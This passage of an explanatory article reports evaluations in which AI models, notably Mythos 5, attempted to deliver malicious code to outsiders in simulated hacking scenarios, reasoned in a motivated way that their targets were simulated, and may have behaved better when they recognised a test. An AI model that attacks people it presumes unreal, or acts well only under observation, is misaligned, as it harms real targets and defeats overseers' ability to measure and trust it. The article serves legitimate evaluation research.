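Järviniemi and colleagues describe Mythos 5's reasoning as "motivated". They listed 15 kinds of invalid argument it made about the maintainer, such as inferring that the maintainer was an AI agent because there were instructions for an AI coding assistant. All 15 favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, whereas honest mistakes should sometimes point the other way. Mythos 5 also became more likely to say that the maintainer was simulated as its attack went on. An AI grader reviewed the tool outputs from 25 of these replays. In 18 it found evidence against a link between the maintainer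 and the exercise, in six it found no evidence, and in one it found evidence for a link.

This is better support than a few striking quotations, because it compares the model's conclusions with what the evidence would justify. It still doesn't establish the model's goals. Järviniemi and colleagues think the bias is probably towards completing assigned tasks, but say this is difficult to analyse.

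They next tested whether the behaviour extended beyond one log. An automated pipeline wrote 100 simulated scenarios, each a cybersecurity challenge with a stated target and a summary of failed attempts. They ran each scenario two to five times per model and counted the episodes in which the model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

| Model | Episodes | Attempted delivery | Main reason given for not attacking |
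|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical barriers |

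For Mythos 5, the Wilson interval is 56–64% if the episodes are independent and 50–69% if episodes of the same scenario always have the same outcome. Either way, the attack in July was not a rare outcome for this model in this kind of situation. For Opus 5.5, which had a clean record, the 95% upper bounds under these two assumptions are 1.0% and 3.0%, respectively.

The last column matters for dispositions. Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 both have a rate of zero, but GPT-5.5 mostly held back because it saw practical obstacles, so its rate could rise in scenarios where an attack is easier. Opus 4.8's rate may also be too low, because 153 of its 200 episodes filled the model's context before reaching the planned number of turns.

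Mythos 5.1 did something severely harmful in 33% of episodes in Anthropic's hacking exercise, but attempted delivery, the last stage of an attack, in only 0.3% of AISI's episodes. Anthropic's exercise counted even a fake identity as severely harmful, and the two tests used different scenarios. Their rates therefore need not match, even if both tests measure the same disposition.

### Why did the newer models behave better?

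Anthropic ran its models five times on each of 12 scenarios designed to elicit biased reasoning, and had a grader score each model's 60 episodes from 1 (best) to 10. Mythos 5 averaged about 4, Opus 5 about 1.7 and Mythos 5.1 about 1.6. Anthropic suggests that changes in training explain the improvement. It also compared the final Mythos 5, which averaged 4.1, with a version trained from the same midpoint on more *alignment environments*, which averaged 2.8. In one kind of alignment environment, the task is impossible and the model earns a reward only if it accepts failure without trying to get around the obstacle. Anthropic now considers it a mistake to have left such environments out of Mythos 5's training.

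Järviniemi and colleagues don't think the later Anthropic models' lower attack rates can be confidently credited to better alignment. In their 100 scenarios, Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of episodes, while the later models raised it much more often. When asked afterwards what the evaluation was for, Mythos 5 identified an alignment test in 45% of answers, and the later models did so more often. The later models may have behaved well because they recognised the test.

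Anthropic's training experiment is better evidence than a comparison of released models, because the two versions share half their training. But it measured reasoning rather than harmful actions, and it doesn't exclude AISI's explanation, because training on impossible tasks could also teach a model to recognise staged ones. It would help to know how often each version suspected a test.

If Opus 5 had the same underlying tendency as Mythos 5, a fall in the attack rate from 60% to 1% would mean that it recognised the test and held back in about 98% of the episodes in which it would otherwise have attacked. For Mythos 5.1 the figure is 99.5%. These rates are high, but a model can act on a suspicion without mentioning it, so the share of episodes with explicit suspicion can't rule them out.

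### A bias that more episodes don't reduce

Evaluation awareness can distort a measured rate in either direction. A model that suspects a test of its conduct may behave better than usual, which makes the rate too low. A model that thinks its targets are simulated may feel free to attack them, which makes the rate too high. Let a be the share of test episodes in which the model recognises the test, r its rate of misbehaviour when it doesn't, and r′ its rate when it does. The evaluation then measures

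(1 − a)r + ar′.

If the model never suspects a test in real use, its rate there is r, and the bias in the measured rate is a(r′ − r). This bias doesn't depend on the number of episodes, so running more of them reduces only the random variation around the measured rate.

Suppose an agent misbehaves in 20% of real episodes, recognises 90% of tests and never misbehaves in a test it recognises. Its rate of misbehaviour in tests is then 2%. An evaluator who sees one bad episode in 60 gets a Wilson interval of 0.3% to 8.9%, and one who sees 120 bad episodes in 6,000 gets 1.7% to 2.4%. Both intervals exclude the true 20%, and the larger sample only narrows the interval around the wrong rate. Tests can also overstate the rate. An agent that misbehaves in 1% of real episodes, but in 30% of those it takes for a simulation, would misbehave in 15.5% of tests if it recognised half of them.

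Counting only the episodes without signs of awareness helps a little. If a model voices suspicion in 80% of 300 episodes, 60 remain, and if all 60 are clean, the upper bound is 4.9%. This bound assumes that the model suspected nothing whenever it voiced no suspicion. It also assumes that the scenarios that aroused no suspicion resemble real use, but they may be the ones with the least opportunity for harm.

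Making the test more realistic reduces the bias itself, but realism is becoming harder to achieve. In AISI's 100 scenarios, 89% of GPT-6 Astra's episodes included a statement that the tool results were fabricated, compared with 24% for GPT-5.6 Sol and less than 10% for the other models. For this reason, Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of their main analysis of the replays.

They nevertheless advise evaluators to treat misconduct in a simulation as important evidence, even when the model's output includes a claim that nothing is real. Such claims can be false. Järviniemi and colleagues cite an OpenAI figure of 0.76% for the rate of simulation awareness in the company's internal use. If a model's output included such claims in 90% of tests and 0.76% of real episodes, and real episodes outnumbered tests by a thousand to one, almost nine in ten of the claims would come from real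 use, where any resulting harm would be real.
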